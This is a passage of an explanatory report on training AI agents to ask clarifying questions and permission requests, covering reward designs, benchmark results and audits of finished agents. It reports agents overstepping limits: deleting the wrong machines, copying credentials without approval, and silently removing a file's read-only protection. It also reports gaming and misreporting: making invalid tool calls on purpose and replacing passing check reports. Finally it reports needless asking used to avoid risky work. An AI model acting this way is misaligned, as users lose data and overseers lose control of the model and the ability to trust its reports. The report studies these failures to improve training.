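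Measured against human judgments, this scripted human has a precision of 97% and a recall of 91%, so it replies that about one good question in eleven is irrelevant. In training, the agent would lose reward for such a question and might learn to avoid asking it.

The benchmark scores asking with a measure called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about, and

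$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The first results showed a large drop when models had to find the gaps themselves. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts:

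| Model | SQL, all answers supplied | SQL, had to ask | Code, all answers supplied | Code, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The drop is large largely because a solution needs every gap filled. Claude found 61% of the gaps in the SQL tasks. If it found each one independently, it would find all four gaps in a typical task about 14% of the time, and would do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to its actual score.

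Models also failed in different ways. The two GPT models rarely asked. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, but only 36% of them targeted a gap. Claude sometimes stated in its reasoning that a task was infeasible but submitted an answer anyway. Noticing a problem and acting on it therefore seem to be separate skills.

Newer models do far better. On Scale Labs' current leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 solves 79.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 solves 77.3% and Grok 4.7 solves 76.0%, each with a margin of error of about four points. These models have to ask for answers, but their scores are within the 75% to 89% range that the four models in the original study reached with every answer supplied.

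Some of the rise may come from changes in the test. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24% in the original study and now scores 38.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 20% to 35.3%, although GPT-5.4 barely moved. Scale has also released 200 of the 300 tasks, so newer models may have been trained on them. Better coding models do not automatically get better at asking, as Claude Opus 4.8 scores below Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores below GPT-5.5.

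### The HiL-Bench reward

Trinh and colleagues also used the registry to train a model. They considered Ask-F1 too sparse a signal for reinforcement learning, so they split it into a reward for each question and a reward at the end. Each question $q$ earns

$$r(q) = \begin{cases} +0.3 & \text{if it targets a gap that is still open} \\ -0.1 & \text{if it is irrelevant or repeats a resolved gap} \end{cases}$$

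At the end, the agent also receives the share of gaps it found, $|B_{\text{found}}|/|B|$.

These numbers imply a threshold for asking. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new one earns 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end. If the question has probability $x$ of doing so, it pays when

$$0.55x - 0.1(1-x) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad x > \frac{0.1}{0.65} \approx 15\%$$

The threshold is about 14% with three gaps and about 17% with five, so an agent that maximizes this reward should ask even when it expects most of its questions to miss.

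A gate sets the final reward to zero if the agent has found no gaps. The gate changes nothing, because the share of gaps found is already zero in that case, although Trinh and colleagues say it prevents policies that avoid asking entirely. An agent that asks one bad question gets −0.1, which is worse than the 0 it would get for staying silent. The incentive to ask comes entirely from the rewards for finding gaps, and the agent has to find some gaps by chance before it can learn from those rewards.

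The reward also tolerates needless questions better than Ask-F1 does. Suppose one agent finds all four gaps and asks four irrelevant questions along the way, while a second finds three gaps and wastes no questions:

| | Ask-F1 | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Four gaps found, four irrelevant questions | 67% | 1.8 |
| Three gaps found, no irrelevant questions | 86% | 1.65 |

The second agent scores higher on Ask-F1, but the first earns more reward. The reward's ranking is arguably right for these tasks, since filling three of a task's four gaps is not enough to solve it. The second agent might still be better to work with for a person answering the questions.

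This reward does not include the task score, so an agent could ask perfect questions and then abandon the task without losing any reward. That did not happen in the experiment. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B on 120 tasks in each domain, in separate runs, and tested it on 30 others. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. A model trained only on SQL also improved on code, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something more general than which database columns tend to be ambiguous. The paper shows the gains in a chart but does not state the figures. With 30 test tasks per domain, each task counts for 3.3 percentage points, so small differences would mean little.

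### When a model judges the question

Building a registry of gaps takes a lot of human work. Trinh and colleagues put every task through five or six rounds of human review. A cheaper option is to have a model judge whether each question was a good one. Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on about 25,000 synthetic conversations about booking hotels, trains and restaurants. The reward is

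$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{clarify}}$$

The first term is 1 if the model writes out its reasoning and then a question, each between the proper markers. The second is a judge's score for whether the question is relevant, clear and specific and moves the task forward. As in the HiL-Bench experiment, the model gets no reward for completing the task.

In conversations with a simulated user, the trained model completed 46.2% of its tasks, compared with 25.6% before training. The conversations also got shorter, from 8.1 turns to 5.8, probably because a well-chosen early question saved several exchanges later. But reinforcement learning was hardly better than a simpler method, in which the model learned from pairs of conversations with and without the necessary question. That method reached 45.7%, and the difference between the two is well within the margin of error.

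Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward has no penalty for needless questions. Its format term even favors them, because a turn with reasoning and a question can get the full mark, while a turn with reasoning alone gets only part of it, even if the agent has everything it needs. The training conversations all involve some ambiguity, and the test conversations come from the same collection. The results are therefore little evidence of how the agent would behave with a user who had been perfectly clear.

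### A bonus that also covers clear requests

The method that Li and colleagues developed, CIGAsk, adds clear requests to the training data and penalizes questions about them. Each training question carries a label that says whether it is ambiguous. At the end of a rollout, the agent gets:

| | The agent asked | The agent did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| The question was ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| The question was clear | −0.3 | 0 |

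Taken alone, this bonus favors asking when the chance of ambiguity is above one third. If that chance is $a$, asking earns $0.3a - 0.3(1-a)$ on average and staying silent earns $-0.3a$. These are equal at $a = 1/3$. This threshold is more than twice the one in HiL-Bench, although neither reflects how much harm a wrong guess would do.

The bonus covers whether the agent asked but not whether the question was any good. For that, Li and colleagues measure what the answer changed. They keep a frozen copy of the model and have it estimate the probability of the correct final answer $y^*$ twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once without it. The counterfactual information gain of the question is the difference in log probability:

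$$\text{IG}_t = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{with the reply}) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{without the reply})$$

The software limits the gain in the log-probability of the correct answer to between −0.5 and 2, then multiplies it by 0.3. If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 60%, the gain is $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, and the reward for asking is about 0.33.

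In one example, a user asked for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", and the table gave figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and answered correctly. The second question earns much more reward because, unlike the first, it makes the correct answer more likely.

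Li and colleagues removed each part of the reward in turn, using a 7B model and questions about financial tables:

| Rewards added to the answer score | Answer score (F1) | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus and information gain | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Bonus only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Information gain only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

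The last row matters for permission requests because an agent trained on the answer score alone asked about fewer than one in eleven ambiguous questions, even on tasks where asking leads directly to better answers. Rewarding information gain made the questions more useful but could not make the agent ask often, since a rollout without a question gets none of that reward. These figures come from single training runs, so small differences between rows are unreliable.

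In one sense, the best version still asks for clarification too often. Only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so at the rates in the first row, about 61% of the agent's requests for clarification would concern clear questions. The same reward can evidently produce quite different behavior in different models. When Li and colleagues used this method on Gemma-2-9B, the agent asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones, so about 17% of its requests would concern clear questions.

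When the model being trained scored its own questions, in place of the frozen copy, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the agent asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous questions. Li and colleagues attribute this to the measure shifting as the model changes.

### The effect of a weak simulator

Information gain depends on the simulated user giving the right reply. To test this, Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o, their usual simulator, with two smaller models that had the same information about what the user meant:

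| Simulator | Answer score (F1) | Asked when ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.795 | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.783 | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.677 | 46.2% |

The 7B simulator did almost as well as GPT-4o, but with the 3B simulator, the agent learned to ask roughly half as often. The researchers checked eight conversations by hand. The 7B simulator's reply matched the user's intent in all eight, and the 3B simulator's reply matched in one. In one conversation, the user meant general and administrative expenses, but the 3B simulator said research and development.

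A reply like that can lower the probability of the correct answer, so a sensible question earns little reward or even loses some. The agent then asks less because its simulated user is unreliable. Similarly, an approver that gives wrong answers could teach an agent to stop requesting permission.

### A limit on the user's patience

A limit on answers restricts how many useful questions an agent can ask without penalizing it for each one. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested this on requests for images in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They started from detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between one and 15 of the details, and had an assistant based on Qwen3-8B question a simulated user. The reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in the assistant's final description.

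A patient simulated user answered every question. An impatient one stopped after $p$ answers, where $p$ was random:

$$\Pr(p \le b) = \left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}$$

Here $B$ is the maximum number of questions. When $B = 10$, the user gives up within the first five questions about 35% of the time. The assistant does not know when this will happen, so asking the most valuable questions first seems wise.

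Training helped the assistant recover far more hidden details, and it helped about as much with impatient users as with patient ones. With patient test users and as many questions as there were hidden details, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the details, the one trained on patient users 78.2%, and the one trained on impatient users 76.4%. With impatient test users, the assistant trained on patient users was also slightly ahead, at 69.1% against 65.9%. When the assistants could not ask questions, all three recovered less than 20%, so the improvement came from the questions and answers rather than from better guessing.

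The reward may explain why impatient training brought no advantage. It counted every hidden detail equally, so the order of the questions made little difference. Training also had the assistants keep asking until they reached the limit or the user stopped, so they never practiced deciding when to stop. When Pranav M R and colleagues let the trained assistants decide whether to ask another question, the assistants recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to keep asking, mostly because they stopped too soon.

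The researchers also tested the assistant trained on patient users with 76 people, each of whom did six rounds of trying to reproduce a photograph. People answered an average of 2.8 questions per round from the trained assistant, compared with 4.9 from the untrained one, and the resulting images were closer to the originals. Rounds took 440 seconds instead of 534. But the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. A limit on the number of questions leads the agent to ask longer ones, and a reward for permission requests might do the same.

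### What laboratories disclose

The companies that build the leading agents say much less about how they train these agents to ask for confirmation. Their system cards, the safety reports they release with new models, contain some of the few public statements about this training.

In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) released a new version of Operator, an agent that used a web browser for the user. Its training included safety data meant to teach the model when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. The new version asked for confirmation in 94% of the test cases that called for it, up from 92% for its predecessor, and in every financial transaction. OpenAI did not say how often the agent asked needlessly, which matters because an agent that asked before every click would have scored 100%.

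OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Codex models had been more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits partway through the rollout, and rewarded the model if it did not undo them.

This rewards an agent for leaving the user's work alone, even if it works around the edits without asking. OpenAI added the asking separately, through instructions in the Codex command-line tool that tell the model to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing. The simulated user in this design creates situations in which a careful agent would ask, but it doesn't approve requests or answer questions. The same technique could make permission environments more realistic.

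Later system cards report how finished models behave. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers accidental destruction of data and user confirmations during computer use. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though it rarely did so. OpenAI also reports significantly fewer unauthorized transactions, data losses and similar actions for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. These comparisons cannot show whether a reward for asking contributed to these differences, because many other things changed between the models.

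### Adapting the designs to permission

The rest of this section is inference. It combines parts of the published designs into a reward for permission requests, and none of the experiments above tested the combination.

The environment first needs three kinds of case. In the branch example, they could be:

- **Asking is required, and the answer is yes.** The user says "clean up old branches", and would agree to deleting them from the server as well.
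- **The user has already given authority.** The instruction is "clean up old branches, including on the server".
- **Asking is required, and the answer is no.** The user says "clean up old branches", but colleagues still need the ones on the server.

The first and third cases should look identical to the agent until it gets an answer. Otherwise it could learn to spot the cases that end in refusal and never need to ask. The second case stops it from learning to ask before every deletion.

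The request also needs a score that doesn't depend on the approver's decision. In the first and third cases, the agent has the same information when it asks, so asking is equally right in both. If only approved requests earned a bonus, the agent would learn to ask about actions that approvers tend to accept. It would have the least reason to ask about doubtful actions, where a request is most useful.

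For illustration, suppose the agent earns 1 for doing everything the user allows, or 0.5 if it leaves permitted work on the server undone. It gets a bonus of 0.3 for a request when authorization is missing, pays 0.1 for a request when it already has authorization, and loses 1 for any unauthorized deletion:

| What the agent does | Required, answer yes | Already authorized | Required, answer no |
|---|---|---|---|
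| Asks and follows the answer | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Deletes from the server without asking | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Cleans up only the local branches | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Asks, then deletes whatever the answer | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Asking and following the answer is the best policy when a request is required, and acting at once is best when the user has already given authority. If a refusal cancelled the bonus, the top right entry would fall to 1.0, no better than never asking. If the environment also treated a refused request like an irrelevant question in HiL-Bench and subtracted 0.1, asking would be worse than never asking.

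Rewarding refused requests creates a loophole, because an agent lacks authorization for almost everything. It could ask to delete the whole repository, collect the 0.3 reward, and keep making unreasonable requests. The environment therefore needs a list of the risky actions that each task plausibly calls for, much like the registry in HiL-Bench. It would reward a request for each listed action once and penalize any other request. The designer must still decide which requests are reasonable.

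The penalty for acting without authorization also has to reflect the harm. If $m$ is the probability that authorization is missing and $\lambda$ is the penalty, asking beats deleting without asking when

$$m > \frac{0.1}{0.4 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the threshold is about 7%. If wrongly deleting a branch is 100 times as bad as an interruption, the decision rule for costly mistakes puts the threshold near 1%, which would require a penalty of about 9.6. A reward that applies the same penalty to every violation would make the agent as cautious with a temporary file as with a colleague's branch.

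Information gain is harder to adapt, because it rewards surprising answers. If the frozen model gives a 97% chance that the user will agree, a correct yes yields a gain of only 0.03, while a correct no yields 3.5, or 2 after the limit that Li and colleagues apply. This helpfully rewards a useful refusal, but the gain is the same for a trivial file as for a production server, so it would need to be weighted for harm. The reward would also penalize the agent whenever the approver's answer contradicted the hidden record, as the 3B simulator's replies seem to have done.

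The effort penalties in PPP transfer more easily to permission requests. A request that names the branches, the server and the date of each branch's last commit is easy to answer, so it could carry no penalty when authorization is missing. A request such as "May I clean up the server?" makes the approver find out what would be deleted, so it could carry a penalty of 0.1 or more. The environment itself should fill in or check the branches, server and dates.

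Limiting the approver's patience could teach the agent to save its requests for the actions that matter most, as long as the penalties differ between actions. An agent that used up that patience asking about temporary files would have to leave the server's branches alone, even if the user would have let it delete them.

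## How training produces agents that ask too much or too little

In reinforcement learning, the change in how often an agent asks depends only on what the score measures and what the agent happens to try. If the score doesn't penalize questions, the agent can use them to avoid risky work, and if the agent almost never asks, training has few requests to reinforce. Most of the training experiments on these two failures concern clarification questions, while the measurements of trained agents concern authorization.

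### When a question is the safest move

Suppose a coding agent earns +1 for an edit that the user accepts, −2 for an edit that the user did not want, and 0 for asking a question. If the user would accept the edit with probability $p$, making it is worth

$$p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$$

At $p = 0.6$ this comes to −0.2, so the agent does better by asking. It will ask whenever $p$ is below two thirds, even if the answer gives it no useful information, because asking earns 0 either way.

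*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Composer, the coding model in Cursor, learned in 2026 to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor trains Composer partly on real use. It releases a version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and releases it again, as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depends on the edits Composer makes, so Composer could not be penalized for code it had not written.

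Cursor noticed a drop in editing by tracking Composer's edit percentage over time. Without a correction, editing rates fall "precipitously". Cursor changed the reward to stabilize the behavior but has not published the new formula or the size of the drop. In an A/B test, Composer 1.5 received 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, but the test covered the whole training method, so it doesn't show whether this fix helped.

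Cursor's problem was worse than the one in the example, where an agent that is more than two thirds sure still edits. Jackson and colleagues write that a quirk in their reward meant the incentive "never reverses", but they don't explain the quirk. One reward with this property gives 0 for both an accepted edit and a question. The expected reward for an edit is then $-2(1-p)$, which is negative unless the agent is certain.

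Composer had already learned another way to avoid a bad score. Cursor used to discard examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail the task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. A permission environment that drops a rollout from training when a request times out could similarly teach an agent to trigger timeouts when it is likely to fail.

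One way to change the incentive is to continue the rollout after the answer and score what the agent does next. If the answer raises the chance of acceptance to 95%, the later edit has an expected reward of 0.85. A penalty of 0.1 for the question reduces this to 0.75, so the agent should edit without asking only if it is more than about 92% sure the edit will be accepted. It would ask more often than before, but it would keep editing because its questions would lead to edits.

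A designer can also make the reward depend on whether the question was needed. *PACT* (2026) does this for household robots. The robot earns 1 for correctly not asking, $1-c$ for a needed question, $-c$ for a needless one, and −1 for failing to ask when it should. If $q$ is the chance that a question is needed, asking is worth $q - c$ and staying silent is worth $1 - 2q$. The robot should therefore ask when

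$$q > \frac{1+c}{3}$$

which is about 37% for $c = 0.1$. This incentive does reverse, but somebody has to label which questions were needed.

A bonus can also make a model act when it doesn't need to. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers in which a model had used an image-cropping tool. Qwen2.5-VL then used the tool much more often, both on questions it would otherwise have got wrong and on ones it could already answer. Those tool calls didn't interrupt anyone, but a flat bonus for correct rollouts that contain a permission request could similarly teach an agent to ask when it doesn't need to.

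Agents can also learn to ask questions and ignore the answers. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), agents asked new users about their preferences and received one reward at the end. Agents trained with GRPO worked through a fixed list of questions regardless of the replies. They reached 55% to 76% of an oracle's score, compared with 77% to 87% for a method that kept an explicit estimate of the user's preferences. This is probably because a single final reward doesn't distinguish the questions that helped from those that didn't. Agents have even less reason to stop asking when a simulated user patiently answers everything.

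Permission requests can also be a form of avoidance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which asking for confirmation counts as misbehavior if the task is clear and no policy requires confirmation. OpenAI uses the test to check whether a monitor can spot this avoidance in the model's reasoning, so the result does not show how common it is.

### When a guess or a shortcut earns full marks

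In discussing HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues point out that training for task completion does not penalize an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. The agent sometimes solves the right problem by luck.

Suppose a user could mean either of two flight dates, and GRPO compares eight rollouts. One asks which date and books the right flight. The other seven guess, and three guess correctly. Because half the rollouts succeed, each success gets an advantage of +1, including the three lucky guesses, and each failure gets −1. The seven guesses average about −0.14, so training still moves toward asking.

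If no rollout asks, the lucky guesses get all the credit. In a group with $n^+$ successes and $n^-$ failures, each success has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n^-}{n^+}}$$

A lucky guess that is the only success among eight rollouts gets an advantage of about +2.6. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that the GRPO estimator gives its largest advantages to these rare successes, whether they came from reasoning or chance.

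*StateAlign* removes this credit by giving no reward when the agent acts before it has the required information. Its reward also discourages needless questions by multiplying the score by 0.8 for each step before the agent acts, so a rollout that skips an unnecessary question scores higher than one that asks it. When a question is necessary, every successful rollout has the same delay, and the group comparison cancels the penalty.

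A guess is at least wrong some of the time, whereas an unauthorized shortcut like rollout B's can succeed every time.

*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on consent. Bao, Zhang and colleagues trained agents on τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer service tests. The τ²-bench reward also checks only the final database. To imitate users who communicate poorly, they replaced some sentences in the simulated customer's replies with the word "inaudible". When this hid the customer's "yes" to a change, the 4-billion-parameter model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning with a customer whose replies always arrived in full, it went ahead 78% of the time.

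Going ahead did no harm in these cases because the customer had agreed. But the agent would not have known if the customer had refused. It had learned in training to assume consent, and the reward never penalized this.

Some agents keep taking shortcuts they learned in training even when the shortcuts no longer help. In one of Shen's tests, an agent had to repair software components and let automated checks write the reports. The version trained on the task score alone repaired everything and ran the checks, then replaced the passing reports with ones it wrote itself. This broke the procedure and gained nothing, because the work was already complete. The base model made the same repairs and left the reports alone.

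### When the agent hardly ever asks

Even a reward that favors requests can only reinforce the ones the agent makes. If it asks in 1% of rollouts, the chance that a group of eight contains no request is

$$0.99^8 \approx 0.92$$

A run of 200 updates with 64 tasks each has 12,800 groups, and about 990 of them would contain a request. If only one task in ten calls for a request and the agent asks at random, about 99 groups would contain a useful request. Groups of 64 rollouts would take eight times as much compute, and 53% of them would still contain no request.

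Training also has trouble correcting an agent that asks in 99% of rollouts. About 92% of its groups contain no rollout in which it acted without asking, so training produces little evidence that the questions were needless.

Rare requests may also become rarer. *F-GRPO* (2026) analyzes a simplified model in which the agent picks from a fixed list of actions. When the agent doesn't sample action $i$, the update changes that action's score by

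$$\Delta z_i = -\frac{\eta}{N} S_R\, p_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $N$ is the group size, $S_R$ is the group's total reward and $p_i$ is the action's current probability. If the total is positive, the missing action loses ground without ever having failed.

Bao and colleagues tested whether a bonus would help. They used ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions, again with parts of the user's replies missing. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent, which they had already trained with a clear-speaking user, for another 40 updates. One version earned a 0.1 bonus for any repair move, such as asking for missing information. Another earned it only if the move recovered a hidden detail. A control agent trained on the same data without a bonus.

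Agents trained with either bonus made repair moves about as often as the control did. On 100 new tasks, the differences in success rate ranged from −1.4 to +1.8 percentage points, all within their margins of error.

Bao and colleagues attribute the result to a signal that was too sparse. Only 6.6% of groups under the first bonus and 1.9% under the second received a signal that differed from the task reward. Between 25% and 37% of rollouts earned the first bonus, so repair moves were not especially rare, but a bonus cancels out when every rollout in a group earns it. Every rollout of a given ToolWOZ task was also missing the same sentences, which may have made the rollouts behave alike.

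A bonus of 0.1 also has little effect when the task scores in a group differ. Suppose four of eight rollouts succeed and one of the four earns the bonus. Its advantage is about +1.14, compared with +0.95 for the other successes and −1.00 for the failures. If a failed rollout earns the bonus instead, its advantage is still about −0.84, so training discourages the question along with everything else in that rollout. A tiny penalty or bonus dominates only when all the task scores in a group are equal.

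The agent may not have needed to ask more questions. When Bao and colleagues told it in the prompt that the user's reply might be incomplete, it asked five times as often after a missing sentence, but its success hardly changed. They also copied 150 dialogues at a point where a detail seemed to have gone missing, and continued the copies of each in different ways. Restoring the missing words raised the reward by 11 points. Asking the user once to repeat them recovered 41% of that gain, and asking after every missing sentence recovered 12%.

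An audit found that some of the 150 dialogues still contained every required booking detail. Among the 105 with correct labels, asking once recovered 25%. These were single exploratory runs, but they suggest that rewarding the number of questions would have been a mistake even if the bonus had worked.

### How often finished agents act without asking

Benchmarks of finished agents measure how often agents ask too little, but they cannot show how much of this is due to training and how much to the prompt and the software around the model.

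Qu and colleagues tested agents on ordinary requests that they could complete without overstepping. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are trash, and a third, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A careful agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. Three of the four agent products in the test deleted `.env.old`.

The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% when Qu and colleagues removed the stated scope was for one of three models that they ran in Claude Code, each on 76 scenarios. The other two showed similar increases:

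| Model in Claude Code | Overstepped with the scope stated | Overstepped without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Qu and colleagues chose these scenarios by hand and call the increases an upper bound. When they also varied the wording, files and other details across a larger set, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 points. Still, a training environment that states the scope in every task gives an agent no practice at noticing when authority is missing.

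Results on the full benchmark of 500 scenarios depend even more on the surrounding software. With the permission gates off, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex and 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks than the others, although its figures exclude runs that timed out. Changing the software may therefore increase permission requests more than further training would.

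In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tried to make the test situations harder to recognize as tests. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a language model play the user and the tools from that point. Each of three models continued all 100 sessions in three situations, for 900 audits. A judge could not reliably tell the continued sessions from the real ones.

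In one situation, the user only asked questions, such as "why is this slow?", but Kimi K3 still changed files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in six. When asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek built it and reported that it was "fully feasible". In another situation, the agent's login failed and a colleague's was available nearby. The models used the colleague's login in 1% to 6% of sessions, though in some sessions the agent never came across it.

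In the third situation, the agent had to build a feature in a file that turned out to be read-only. The models got around the protection in 87% to 94% of sessions. In one session, Terra found that somebody had deliberately marked the file as unchangeable. It removed the mark, edited the file and never mentioned this to the user. An agent could mistake a read-only setting for a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written project rule against editing such files or changing their permissions. With the rule in place, DeepSeek and Terra never got around the protection, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 sessions.

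Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, had itself reported that the model was excessively proactive and suspected that training on long tasks was the cause. The audits are consistent with that suspicion but did not test it. They are also weaker because one DeepSeek model both played the user and judged the results, including those of another DeepSeek model.

OpenAI's system card reports similar behavior in GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and Sol continue partial records of its staff's coding sessions with simulated tools, and used a monitor to look for misbehavior. Sol took actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5 did, though OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. OpenAI attributes such behavior to eagerness to finish and a tendency to assume that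 anything not clearly prohibited is allowed.

One incident closely resembles the branch example. A user had authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol could not find them under the names given, it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and force-removed working folders. Sol later acknowledged that this might have destroyed uncommitted work. In another incident, Sol copied login credentials between machines to keep a job running, though the user had not authorized the copying.

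OpenAI suspects that the increase comes partly from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings. Training may also have contributed. Earlier models relied on cautious instructions in the prompt to avoid overwriting users' work. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without those instructions, while also acting more autonomously. Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the overwriting test, so it had learned that limit without becoming more careful in general. The evaluation group METR (2026) also detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

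### Which remedies have evidence

No published experiment has tested any of these remedies on permission requests. The evidence comes from clarification questions, bookings and tool calls.

| Remedy | What it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting both errors separately | Detects over-asking and under-asking | Good for diagnosis, but it corrects neither |
| A balanced mix of tasks | Asking, or not asking, whatever the task | Indirect |
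| Demonstrations before reinforcement learning | Too few requests to learn from | Mixed |
| Comparing similar turns across rollouts | Credit for the wrong step | The best, mainly from one booking benchmark |

Needless questions and missed questions should be reported separately because either rate can improve while the agent's judgment stays the same. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), a prompt that encouraged data-science agents to ask led to many questions on both ambiguous and clear tasks. A more conservative prompt reduced needless questions but also useful ones, and the agents often chose an interpretation without saying so. The prompts changed how readily the agents asked but did not make them better at recognizing ambiguity.

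*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports how often 11 models asked too much or too little on tasks with clear instructions. Needless clarification ranged from 2.6% to 17.3% of runs across models. Of all runs that reached their goal, 4.1% also made unauthorized changes. An agent that always asked would avoid those changes but would fail the tasks and score high on needless clarification. The clarification measure counts only runs that changed nothing, missed the goal and ended with a question, so it excludes runs in which an agent asks needless questions and then finishes the task.

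A balanced training mix includes tasks where the agent should ask and tasks where it should act. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) trained a model to list possible interpretations of a request, using three ambiguous examples for each clear one. The clear examples were meant to keep the model from listing several interpretations when only one made sense. The 3:1 ratio was a design choice, so its use isn't evidence that it is the right ratio.

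Training also has to reward the right behavior in each kind of task. *Bench2Robust* (2026) mixes solvable tasks with impossible ones, where the agent should stop and escalate. An agent that escalates too early on a solvable task loses the reward for completing it, but it gets no positive reward for correctly giving up on an impossible one. In a permission environment with the same gap, the agent would learn from the reward when not to ask, but would have to learn when to ask some other way.

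Even if a training mix balances tasks that require permission with tasks that don't, superficial cues may still reveal which is which. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that agents learned to pick tools from such cues in the prompt when the cue matched the right tool often enough. The effect largely disappeared when the cue matched less than about 80% of the time. Adding a reward for using tools only when necessary removed the shortcuts without hurting task performance. Similarly, if nearly every training task that mentions a server requires permission, an agent might learn to ask whenever it sees the word "server". The experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues on praise also support removing such shortcuts, since the agents improved only after seeing similar instructions with and without authorization.

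Demonstrations address the shortage of requests. If imitating worked examples raises the rate of asking from 1% to 20%, the share of groups of eight attempts with no request falls from 92% to about 17%. *AgentAsk* (2025) starts with examples of when, whom and what to ask in a team of agents. Imitation alone may not generalize to new situations. *When and What to Ask* (2026) added reinforcement learning because imitation generalized poorly in preliminary results. Demonstrations also don't change a reward that doesn't depend on authorization, and later training under that reward could remove the habit of asking.

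Bao and colleagues' remedy combines a small set of demonstrations with a change in how training compares rollouts. Ordinary GRPO gives every turn in a dialogue the same advantage, so a useful question gets the same credit as a failed search repeated five times. Their method, state-grouped policy optimization (STAGPO), compares individual turns as well as whole rollouts.

Before each action, the agent writes a hidden note of what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. The software reduces the note to the pending booking, the kinds of detail the agent already has, and the result of its last tool call. Turns that match on all of these form a group if they come from at least three of the eight rollouts. If a dialogue of $T$ turns ends with reward $R$, turn $t$ has the discounted return $G = 0.95^{\,T-t}R$, and its extra advantage is

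$$A^{\text{step}} = \frac{G - \bar G}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar G$ is the average return in the group of turns and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards for the whole task. The software limits this to between −3 and 3 and adds it to the usual advantage.

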